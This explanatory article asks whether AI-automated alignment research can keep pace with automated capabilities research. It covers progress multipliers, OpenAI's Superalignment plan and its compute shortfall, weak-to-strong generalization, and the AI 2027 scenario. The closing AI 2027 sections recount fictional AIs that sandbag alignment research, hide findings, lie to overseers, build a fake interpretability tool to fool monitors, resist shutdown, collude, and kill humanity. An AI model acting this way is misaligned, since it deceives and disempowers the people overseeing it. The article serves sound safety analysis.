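# Whether automated alignment research keeps pace with automated capabilities research in AI scenarios

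## What it means for alignment research to keep pace

Companies that build advanced AI systems do two kinds of research on them. Capabilities research makes the systems able to do more, or to do the same with fewer resources, for example through a better training method or a way to run a model on fewer chips. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. Alignment researchers train models to be honest, study their internal workings (interpretability), and test how they behave when they could gain from misbehaving. Many authors use the broader term "safety research", which also includes protection against misuse.

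AI systems already do a good part of alignment and capabilities research, and several scenarios of advanced AI describe a time when they do most of both. Much in those scenarios depends on the relative rate, meaning how fast alignment research then moves compared with capabilities research. If AI speeds up both equally, developers may learn to control each new system about as fast as they learn to build it. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a case in which alignment research still depends on human labour but capabilities research no longer does. He expects developers in that case to quickly build systems too capable for people to control, unless they hold back a great deal.

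*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides research into coming up with ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. A company might use AI only to suggest hypotheses, or it might have teams of AI systems carry out every stage. An automated alignment researcher is an AI system near the fully automated end of that range. It proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human help.

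Capabilities and alignment research go through the same stages, but success is easier to recognise in capabilities research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that capabilities researchers show what a system can do, while alignment researchers must show what it will not do even when someone pushes it to, so the 0.1 percent of test cases it fails matter more to them than the 99.9 percent it passes. Chan and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, particularly if the systems under study hide their misbehaviour.

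### The progress multiplier

Forecasters express the speed-up as a progress multiplier, which is how many weeks of research at the old human pace a company gets done in one week with AI help. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company does in one week what used to take 1.5 weeks. The measure is prominent in *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues about a fictional company that automates its own research.

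A companion piece, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), gives the stricter definition. The multiplier is the number of weeks the leading company would need, if it could not use AI to speed up work on its algorithms, to match one week of progress with free use of AI. The company's computing power, or compute, stays almost fixed in both cases. A multiplier of 10 therefore means that algorithms improve ten times as fast, but overall progress speeds up by less because it also depends on adding chips.

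The multiplier reflects everything that takes time, including waiting for experiments to finish, so a large speed-up in one task can make only a modest difference to the whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that if an AI system made the coding part of research about 100 times faster, research as a whole would go only about 5 times faster, because people would still have to wait for results, discuss them and decide what to try next. They think a system with much better judgement about which experiments to run could raise the multiplier further, even if each experiment took as long as before.

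Published speed-up figures often cover only coding, so they are easy to misread. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo guessed that the coding speed-up at leading companies was about 2x. The evidence ranged from 1.04x to 4x. The 1.04x is the bottom of a range from the evaluation group METR, which METR itself thought too low, and the 4x comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate the speed-up.

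A high multiplier also doesn't guarantee lasting progress. *AI 2027* gives an example in which the cost of training a model of a certain quality has been halving every year, and then the multiplier jumps to 100. The cost now halves every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the easy improvements run out. In alignment, too, if a line of research leads nowhere, AI systems will reach the dead end sooner than people would have.

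The measure is harder to apply to alignment research, which has no agreed unit of progress. Capabilities researchers can compare how much compute a given result takes this year with how much it took last year. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) proposes counting safety progress in halvings of the monthly chance of catastrophe and builds a model on that unit, but notes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research that way. Chan and colleagues propose cruder comparisons that companies could make now. Companies could track how AI systems improve on safety research tasks and on capabilities research tasks, or ask staff on different teams how much faster AI lets them work. For now, any multiplier for alignment research is a guess or a stipulation.

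### The capability frontier and the safety range

The relative speeds of alignment and capabilities research matter because they affect whether a developer stays safe, which Carlsmith describes in terms of a capability frontier and a safety range. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI system it has developed or deployed so far. Its safety range is all the systems, up to some level of capability, that it could develop and deploy safely. The developer is safe while the frontier stays inside the range.

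AI labour can advance both the frontier of AI capabilities and the range of capabilities that developers can use safely. In what Carlsmith calls the AI capabilities feedback loop, more capable systems do better capabilities research, which produces still more capable systems. In the AI safety feedback loop, developers use systems within the safe range to work on alignment and related problems, which widens the range and lets them safely use more capable systems in the next round. A developer can keep the frontier within the safe range by widening the range fast enough or by holding back the frontier, but either way it has to know roughly where both limits are. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp to melt the slime and a weak flashlight to find it, and they need the patience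 to stand still until the way is clear.

Holding back also stalls the safety loop, because no better AI systems arrive while the frontier stands still. The cave analogy leaves this out, though Carlsmith concedes it in a footnote. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies his picture to competition between developers and finds a drawback to speed as well. If development goes twice as fast, each generation of systems is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to use it for alignment. A developer would therefore do best to slow down once its systems are useful enough to justify the delay. Carlsmith calls this zone the "sweet spot", where systems can radically improve alignment work (and other protections) but cannot yet disempower humanity. He is unsure that it exists, or that developers would stay in it for long if it did.

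In a comment on the essay, John Wentworth objected that most measures move both lines at once. He also found the safety range ambiguous, because what a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be far above what it would deploy safely in practice. Carlsmith accepted that the lines are not independent but kept the simplification. It seems good enough for comparing two speeds, but Wentworth's second point still matters, because alignment results widen the range in practice only if the company applies them, and a company in a hurry may not.

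### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the next model needs 12 months of capabilities work and 12 months of alignment work at the pace of human researchers without AI help, and that the two can run in parallel. At that pace, both finish after a year.

Now suppose AI systems make capabilities research 10 times as fast and alignment research 3 times as fast. The capabilities work takes 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2 months, and the alignment work takes 12 ÷ 3 = 4 months. To stay inside its safety range, the developer has to hold the finished model back for 2.8 months. Alignment research has fallen behind even though it is three times as fast as before. If the developer proceeds without waiting, it will have done only 3.6 of the 12 months of alignment work by the time the model is ready.

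Whether a 2.8-month delay is long depends on the developer's lead time, meaning how long it could stop advancing before its nearest competitor caught up. Gan uses an AI Futures Project estimate of about a year. One delay fits easily within that time, but the delays add up from model to model, and four of them come to 11.2 months.

Equal multipliers would close the gap only if the amount of work stayed the same. Let AI speed up both fields tenfold, and let the next model need twice as much alignment work as before, 24 months at the human pace. That work now takes 2.4 months against 1.2 for capabilities, and the developer again has to wait, this time for 1.2 months. To avoid any delay it would need an alignment multiplier of 20. If the requirement doubled once more for the model after that, the wait would grow to 3.6 months. In general:

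delay = (alignment work ÷ alignment multiplier) − (capabilities work ÷ capabilities multiplier)

A result of zero or less means that alignment research has kept pace.

### Four quantities behind the relative rate

Whether alignment research keeps pace depends on the share of compute and AI labour that a developer gives to it, how much AI speeds it up, how far people can trust its results, and how much alignment work each new model requires.

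Developers have the most direct control over alignment's share of resources. In Gan's scenario, half of the company's compute goes to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to serving customers. Giving alignment more would help, though probably with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that capabilities research has to quadruple its compute to double its speed. If the same were true of alignment research, raising its multiplier from 3 to 10 through added compute alone would take about eleven times as much, and a company that started at 5 percent would end up giving alignment more than half of its compute. Competition discourages such a shift, since a company afraid of losing its lead has reason to put its people and AI systems to work on capabilities.

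How much AI speeds up alignment work depends on which skills AI systems acquire first. Carlsmith worries that the skills useful for alignment may arrive much later than those that automate capabilities research. Gan's main numerical scenario assumes an extreme version of this, in which better models make capabilities research ten times as fast for the same compute by the end of the scenario, while the yield of safety research stays flat. Gan relaxes this assumption elsewhere in the paper, and also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Even if Amodei is right, the rate of safety research relative to capabilities research would still fall if AI helped capabilities research more.

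Alignment work that people cannot rely on does not widen the safety range. If half of the alignment results in the example above prove wrong and researchers have to replace them, the effective multiplier drops from 3 to 1.5, the work takes 8 months, and the delay grows from 2.8 months to 6.8. An error that nobody notices is worse, because it causes no delay and the developer goes ahead believing the work is complete. The danger is greatest where the end product is itself a judgement, such as the estimate in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) of the probability that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a goal that it hides from its developers).

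The amount of alignment work that each model requires is perhaps the hardest to estimate. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), a researcher's informal overview, reports that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Dishonesty and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) remained unsolved, and developers also had to learn to monitor very large numbers of agents at once. This suggests that the amount of work required grows as models become more capable. It might grow slowly, according to the overview, because models showed little sign of scheming or colluding, so developers could use some models to monitor others. If models began to scheme or collude, even measuring alignment would become hard, and the amount of work required could increase suddenly.

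Gan's scenario quantifies such a requirement, using the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measurements. A regulator caps the chance of catastrophe at roughly 1 percent a month. Without protection, the risk from the most capable model would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. That takes at least 17.2 months with all of the company's compute on safety research. Development at full speed takes 18 months and the regulator allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months. If safety research were only 0.57 times as productive as Gan supposes, it would use up all 30 months and leave no compute for building the model.

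## OpenAI's Superalignment plan and what became of it

If each new model needs more alignment work than the last, AI systems may have to do much of that work themselves. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, built a plan on this idea in 2022. He argued that researchers could aim for a "minimal viable product", meaning an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. They would not have to solve alignment for all future systems on their own.

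An automated alignment researcher would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. It also would not need access to the open internet or have to reveal everything it knew, as long as some of its answers helped. Leike thought alignment research had more good ideas than people to pursue them. An automated researcher would let a company turn compute, and therefore money, into alignment progress.

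Leike also saw a risk that his proposal would speed up capabilities more than alignment. Day-to-day empirical alignment work looks much like ordinary machine-learning research, so a system that can do one can probably do the other. He expected companies to automate machine-learning research anyway, and concluded that his proposal would not change the overall pace of AI progress. That may answer the objection that the proposal does harm, but it doesn't show that alignment research would keep up.

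### Whether judging research is easier than doing it

The proposal relies on people being able to tell good alignment research from bad. Leike found it much easier to judge whether an idea was promising than to come up with one, and believed this held for many kinds of work. A model could then produce a hundred ideas, or a million, and people would pick the best. He gave the same reason for optimism in a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He also pointed out that if people cannot recognise a good proposal from a machine, they will have the same trouble with one from a colleague.

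Readers of the forum LessWrong disputed this in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a link to Leike's post. They mainly objected that a system trained to impress reviewers may learn to fool them. In one commenter's example, which used invented numbers, 2^200 possible texts would look to a reviewer like promising alignment proposals, but only 2^100 of them would work. A proposal drawn at random from the promising ones would then have a 1 in 2^100 chance of working, and further selection for looking good would not improve the odds.

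Another commenter replied that the same calculation would also count against human researchers, who do sometimes write good proposals, and that people in mathematics and computer science recognise a good result far more easily than they find one. The critics answered that human authors make honest mistakes but seldom select their proposals for the ability to slip past a reviewer. They added that recognising good work can itself take years of research. Designing AES, a widely used cipher, may have taken only a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had already spent learning what makes a cipher secure.

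Leike doubted that people on their own could reliably reject every bad proposal, but he was fairly optimistic that people with AI assistants would be better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. Accepting a bad proposal could be disastrous, while missing a good one would matter little because the model could produce more. His plan therefore needed AI systems that help people find flaws as well as AI systems that do research.

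One participant in the thread gave roughly even odds that AI systems would become better than people at advancing AI before they made much progress on alignment.

### The July 2023 plan

OpenAI made the idea a company programme in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a cofounder, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI thought such systems could arrive within the decade and admitted it did not know how to control them. Its main alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for behaviour that people rate highly. The method fails once people can no longer tell whether the behaviour is good.

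The team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of compute, and use it to align superintelligence step by step. According to *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, Leike thought this required a model capable of doing the research and a way to make it do so honestly. OpenAI had tried GPT-4, then its best model, and had not found it very useful for alignment research. A capable enough model would have to come from further capabilities research, while the technical plan dealt with aligning it.

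OpenAI divided that job into three parts. The first was a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge. Scalable oversight would supply some of the training signal. For example, an AI system could point out a suspicious line in a very long program, so that a person needs to check only that line. People would still be unable to check some tasks, so the team also had to understand generalization, meaning how a model trained on work that people can judge behaves on work that they can't.

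Next, the team would check whether the training had succeeded by automating the search for bad behaviour and for problems in the model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether these checks caught them. If the checks missed a planted fault, nobody could trust them to find one that had arisen by accident. A pass would be weaker evidence than a failure, since accidental faults might look different from planted ones.

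OpenAI gave itself four years, until mid-2027, to solve the core technical problems. A solution had to come with evidence that would convince other machine-learning and safety researchers. OpenAI hoped that even if the team fell short, its findings would help the company and others plan. The announcement did not promise to hold back capabilities research in the meantime, and the plan had no rule linking the alignment deadline to the speed of that research.

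OpenAI promised the project "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports Leike's remark that this was not a small amount. But the amount was fixed, based on what the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total compute grew fivefold, the promised compute would be 4 percent of the new total.

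### The weak-to-strong experiment

In December 2023, the team published its best-known result in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Nobody can yet practise supervising a superhuman system, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a weak model supervising a strong one as a stand-in. They hoped that the strong model had already learned most of what a task requires from its general training, and that even flawed supervision would bring that knowledge out. The risk was that the strong model would copy its supervisor's mistakes instead.

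The researchers first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They trained a large model on those labels. They then trained the same large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

performance gap recovered = (strong model trained by weak model − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

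Suppose the weak model gets 60 percent of answers right and the strong model would get 80 percent with perfect supervision. If the strong model reaches 70 percent after learning from the weak one, it has recovered half of the gap. A recovery score of zero means the strong model did no better than its supervisor.

The results varied widely by task. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language datasets. Recovery rose to nearly 80 percent when the researchers changed the training to reinforce the strong model's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 40 percent when supervisor and student were closer in size. When the task was to predict which of several chatbot answers people would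 prefer, the strong models usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap, and almost never more than 20 percent.

The weak third result raises the most doubt about the plan, because OpenAI used models that predict human preferences to align ChatGPT. Burns and colleagues also tested a small version of the process the plan depended on, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one. Adding two intermediate-sized models between the weakest and the strongest clearly improved results on chess, but in preliminary tests it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences.

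The strong models did pick up some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between the two models was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the strong model fitted the faulty labels more closely. A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also found that too much training on weak labels does harm, and that the supervisor has to be accurate and judge well when it is likely to be wrong.

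Burns and colleagues warned that their setup might make the problem look easier than it is. Their strong models had learned from text written by people, which included plenty of human-level work, but no comparable record of superhuman work exists. Future models may also know human behaviour so well that they can easily imitate a human judge, while today's large models have little practice in imitating small ones. Burns and colleagues presented their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend them for use. By 2026, Anthropic had AI agents working on weak-to-strong supervision.

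### The missing compute and the end of the team

The team lasted ten months. In November 2023 Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work, and OpenAI announced his departure in May 2024. Leike resigned days later, and the company disbanded the team of about 25 people, reassigning those who remained. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

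OpenAI never gave the Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, according to about six people familiar with the team's work who spoke to the magazine Fortune. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI's quarterly budgets gave the team far less than 20 percent. Researchers could request extra chips between budgets, but the leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

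The same source said nobody had told the team how to count the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. All the sources agreed that the team never had close to 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had by then replied to Leike's public criticism. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized rigorous testing of models under development much more than theoretical work to make future models safe.

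The episode shows how weak a public pledge can be when a company allocates its chips every three months. The announcement set no schedule and gave outsiders no way to check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. Compute used for alignment cannot train the next product or serve customers, so the team had to defend its share repeatedly. Kahn's sources said the team lost the only member with enough influence to do so when Sutskever left.

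It is harder to say how much commercial pressure was to blame. Leike blamed the priority OpenAI gave to products. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, which suggests that internal politics played a part, though one said the shortage had existed from the start. All of them spoke anonymously, and Kahn gives no figures for other teams, which may have been short of chips too.

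One company's conduct is also weak evidence of how others would behave. The technical idea remained untested because the team never had a model good enough to serve as an automated alignment researcher. With the full 20 percent, the team would presumably have done more research, but this case doesn't show whether such a model would have kept pace with automated capabilities research.

### Aschenbrenner and the need for a lead

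Weeks after the team ended, a former member, Aschenbrenner (2024), set out a similar plan in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the coming decade of AI. His plan was for much harsher conditions, as he expected automated researchers to make a decade or more of machine-learning progress, perhaps in less than a year. In the chapter *Superalignment*, companies first align "somewhat-superhuman" systems, using much the same methods as the OpenAI team had planned to use. If they can trust those systems, they put millions of copies to work on aligning the far more capable systems that follow.

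OpenAI's 2023 plan was to begin with a roughly human-level automated researcher, but Aschenbrenner doubted that such a system would ever exist. He argued that AI abilities develop unevenly, so by the time a system matches human researchers at their hardest tasks, it will be far better than people at others, such as writing code. People would then have trouble judging even the first automated alignment researchers. He agreed with Leike that evaluation is easier than generation, but thought this would help only up to a point, noting that GPT-3 could not reliably catch GPT-4 misbehaving.

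He also asked whether automated alignment research could keep up with automated capabilities research. He thought it might not, because alignment has fewer reliable measures of success and an international race would push companies to advance capabilities at full speed. He wanted companies to be ready to commit a large fraction of their compute, or even a large majority, to alignment during the fastest period, and to delay a training run when safety required it. He thought no company had yet shown much willingness to make major sacrifices for safety.

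Such delays use up a developer's lead, so in the next chapter of his series Aschenbrenner treats a healthy lead as a requirement for safety. The developer would have to build that lead by working fast on capabilities beforehand, which adds to the pressure on competitors.

### Bowman's three chapters

Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, put more emphasis on preparation. *The Checklist* (2024) gives his personal view of what a developer in Anthropic's position would need to do, and he stressed that it did not commit the company to anything. He divided the future into three chapters by what the best models can do. In the first, models cannot yet replace people in most jobs that can be done remotely. In the second, which he called "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", they begin to do so, and AI greatly speeds up research on both capabilities and safety. In the third,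 models are broadly superhuman.

Bowman placed most of the human work in the first chapter, when developers would need to align the early research systems well, though not perfectly, and add safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if the systems tried to cause it. He was willing to accept some risk at that stage because people would not yet trust the systems with the most important decisions and would probably catch misbehaviour in time. In the second chapter, human-level automated researchers would do much of the remaining alignment work, while people still understood it well enough to judge its progress. The core problem had to be solved by the end of that chapter. Bowman thought that if adequate safeguards existed in the third chapter, it would probably be because AI had greatly sped up safety research in the second.

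The length of the second chapter is therefore critical, and a developer may have little control over it. Bowman warned that the chapter could end abruptly if AI-assisted research became self-reinforcing. He also said that staying close to the capability frontier was perhaps the top priority of the first chapter, subject to strict safety constraints, because safety researchers need access to advanced models. A developer then has the awkward task of keeping up with competitors while being ready to pause. Bowman called for financial and practical preparations so that the company could survive a pause.

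### Automated alignment research in company plans, 2025 and 2026

Leike moved to Anthropic, where his team again worked on how to align an automated alignment researcher. In April 2025 researchers at Anthropic wrote that models able to automate much of AI research might plausibly be only a couple of years away. If developers relied on such models for alignment, early systems would do the first work that later safety depended on. The researchers therefore wanted to address soon the risk that models might sabotage safety measures or sandbag, meaning deliberately perform below their ability. An automated alignment researcher that did either could slow alignment research or make it look more advanced than it was.

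In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028. The second date is after mid-2027, the Superalignment team's deadline for using its automated researcher to solve the core of the alignment problem. OpenAI's stated goal had also broadened, from an automated alignment researcher in 2023 to an automated AI researcher of any kind.

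Alignment remained one of OpenAI's reasons for building an automated AI researcher. In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that the company's researchers would need AI systems working alongside them to make enough progress on alignment. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal, and noted that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety or alignment researcher. The company added that it could not assume that alignment would keep pace and did not yet know how to automate its research fully and safely.

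OpenAI still has people working on alignment. Its job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* describes a team that studies how to supervise and correct increasingly capable systems. But OpenAI does not reserve any share of compute for alignment in either the June or the September document, something it at least tried to do with its 2023 pledge.

In an essay published alongside the September document, Pachocki argued that the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was to build defences. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this argument circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument can avoid this circularity if Carlsmith's "sweet spot" exists, and Leike was counting on much the same thing in 2022. But Pachocki also wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough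 to keep scaling up at the maximum rate for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards.

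## The two endings of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a company called OpenBrain, whose Chinese rival is DeepCent, follows a plan much like OpenAI's Superalignment plan. Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published the scenario in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story splits in October 2027, when OpenBrain has signs that its best AI system is sabotaging alignment research and must decide whether to slow down. In the race ending, the company keeps using that system. In the slowdown ending, it goes back to a weaker one that people can understand.

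AI 2027 is meant as a prediction and recommends neither ending. When it was published, its forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to reach this level, but their medians (the dates by which they gave it even odds) were later. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030. Such an AI does the work of the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The forecasters also thought the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

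### The rise to Agent-4

In early 2026, Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a progress multiplier of 1.5. Agent-2 raises it to 3 in January 2027. In March, Agent-3 takes over the coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. The multiplier rises only to 4, because coding was just one of the bottlenecks in research.

OpenBrain then trains Agent-3 to choose experiments and work in large teams. The multiplier reaches 10 in June and 25 in August. In June, research would be half as fast without the human staff. By September the company has Agent-4. Each copy is better at AI research than any person, and 300,000 copies work at about 50 times human speed. The multiplier is about 50.

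All these figures describe capabilities research, and *AI 2027* gives no multiplier for alignment research. The closest it comes is a footnote saying that Agent-3 is worse at alignment research than at capabilities research. OpenBrain has trained Agent-3 on a great deal of capabilities research and hardly any alignment research, which *AI 2027* describes as inherently harder to train for. Agent-3 has also absorbed the company's optimism about the risks. *AI 2027* therefore assumes, well before the story splits, that AI helps capabilities research more than alignment research.

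### Why the alignment plan fails

In April 2027, OpenBrain's safety team starts a three-step plan that AI 2027 credits to Leike and Sutskever. The team first trains Agent-3 to follow the Spec, a document setting out OpenBrain's goals and rules for its models. It then looks for signs that the training failed, partly with probes that search the model's internal workings for dishonesty. Once the team is satisfied, it uses Agent-3 to work out how to align the next model.

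The first step partly succeeds. Agent-3 is not plotting against the company, but it has learned to produce work that looks good to OpenBrain even when it isn't. It passes honesty tests on well-defined machine-learning tasks, because researchers can recognize dishonest answers there and train against them. On more philosophical questions, it tells people what they want to hear. The second step is inconclusive, because an aligned model and one biding its time would both behave as Agent-3 does. Most people who know about Agent-3 assume the training worked, and the team moves on to the third step.

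Agent-3 makes some attempt to align Agent-4 to the Spec, but fails. AI 2027 gives much the same two reasons as for the failure of OpenBrain's employees: neither can tell success from failure well enough, and the decision-makers are not willing enough to give up capability or performance for safety.

Telling success from failure gets harder as research speeds up. People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. Agent-2 helps them, but it understands less than the model it is checking. OpenBrain has about ten experienced researchers and many copies of Agent-3 working on how to align superhuman systems. This team can code experiments very quickly, but it cannot trust Agent-3 to separate real solutions from ones that only look right, so adding copies would produce more results without reducing the need for human judgement.

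OpenBrain puts capability ahead of supervision in how it builds and trains its models. Agent-3 no longer reasons in English text but in "neuralese", which consists of long strings of numbers. Neuralese carries far more information than words, which makes the model more capable, but people cannot read it, which makes the model harder to supervise. AI 2027 notes that if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reasoned mostly in honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the whole story would be more hopeful.

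Agent-4's training follows the same priorities. Most of it rewards success at long, difficult tasks, and only a small part is meant to instil honesty. Copies of Agent-3 and of Agent-4 itself grade the model, but Agent-3 soon cannot understand it, and Agent-4 fails to keep itself aligned. It develops its own goals, which are roughly to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down.

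### How Agent-4 sabotages alignment research

Agent-4 does most of its assigned work properly. It sandbags only on the small part of alignment research that it expects to solve the alignment problem or expose its misalignment. AI 2027 supposes that most alignment research would do neither. Agent-4 also holds back on capabilities research that would lead to its replacement, because it wants the next model to be aligned to Agent-4.

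Such selective sabotage would hardly change the number of finished experiments. If Agent-4 spoiled one alignment project in twenty, OpenBrain would seem to be getting 95 percent of the progress it had hoped for, even if the spoiled projects were the only ones that mattered. A company that compared alignment and capabilities research by volume of work would believe that alignment was keeping up.

Agent-3 detects the sabotage by adding random noise to copies of Agent-4. Noise should not make a model better at anything, yet the noisy copies improve on some alignment tasks. Agent-4 had probably been doing those tasks badly on purpose, and the noise disrupted the effort. It had foreseen such a test and had also underperformed on some unrelated tasks to hide the pattern, but it picked the wrong ones. The probes also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover during work that gives it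 no reason to.

The probes also raise false alarms, so the evidence remains circumstantial. AI 2027 considers it very plausible that a real company would miss scheming of this kind altogether, in which case nobody would call for a slowdown and the second ending would not happen.

The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor. DeepCent is only two months behind. If the multiplier stayed at 50, two months would bring more than eight years of algorithmic progress at the old pace, so the leadership thinks even a short pause would sacrifice a lot of progress. A whistleblower then leaks the team's memo to the press. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which votes on what to do.

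### The race ending

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain revises the Spec and does a little retraining. The warning signs disappear, but Agent-4's goals stay the same.

Agent-4's main job is now to design its successor, Agent-5. It wants Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, so it has its own alignment problem. It starts with the same poor understanding of AI goals as the human researchers, but it has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, and by November 2027 it has solved this problem. Aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 takes such similar research to aligning it to the Spec that Agent-4 can do most of the work openly. When people ask about the rest, Agent-4 pretends it is too complicated for them to understand.

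Automated alignment research therefore keeps pace with capabilities research in this ending, if alignment means only the technical problem of giving a model chosen goals. The research doesn't help OpenBrain because Agent-4 chooses the goals. Faster alignment research would not have helped the company while Agent-4 was doing it.

Supervision also weakens because Agent-5 is cheaper and faster to run than the older models, which makes it hard to justify paying more for a less intelligent monitor. Most of the monitoring falls to Agent-2, which is too far behind Agent-5 to supervise it effectively. Agent-5 also builds a fake interpretability tool that gives correct results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

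China, now three months behind, offers major concessions in return for a pause, and the United States refuses. Both countries give their AI systems more and more power over the economy and the military. The American and Chinese systems secretly agree to build a joint successor that serves them both, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory that its half a million copies had used to coordinate, so they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise and a wider range of opinion.

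The enlarged team takes frozen copies of Agent-4 from earlier weeks, isolates them and asks each the same questions about its past research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated to explain, but they contradict each other on the details. The team learns from these lies that Agent-4 had mostly solved interpretability and hidden its findings so that it could use them to align the next model to itself. OpenBrain now has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, and it brings back older models to continue the work.

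The researchers then build Safer-1, which reasons in English. They avoid training its reasoning to look good, because that could teach the model to hide its real thoughts. They also use software to rephrase the reasoning, which makes it hard for the model to pass on coded messages. Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20, while Agent-4 had reached 70. Safer-1 is also misaligned, since most of its training is the same as Agent-4's, but people can read its plans and stop them. OpenBrain still uses Agent-4, which it distrusts, to help train Safer-1, because people can no longer keep up with frontier research on their own.

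Readable reasoning solves the problem that Agent-3 could not solve. Researchers can try a training method, read the model's thoughts to see which goals it has picked up, and change the method if the goals are wrong. After many rounds, in January 2028, they have Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. They use Safer-2 to oversee Safer-3, which has a more advanced design that people can no longer follow directly. In February, Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200. By April, it has designed Safer-4, which is superintelligent.

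In the slowdown ending, AI systems do all the coding and most of the thinking. People read experiment reports and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and argue about what to do next. AI 2027 estimates that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do this work alone, so the slowdown ending relies on automated alignment research as much as the original plan did.

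That human check is weak by the time of Safer-4, because AI systems have written most of the model's safety case and most of the tests behind it. OpenBrain's staff disagree about whether the model is aligned, and they know they will get no second chance if it is not. Some ask for more time but do not get it, because DeepCent is close behind. In both endings, people trust a superintelligent system on evidence that AI systems produced. The evidence is sound only for Safer-4, because AI 2027 stipulates that the earlier alignment work succeeded in that ending.

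### The price of slowing down

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends October training a model less capable than the one it had in September. By December, DeepCent has caught up. The slowdown has used up OpenBrain's entire two-month lead, although it delays superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028.

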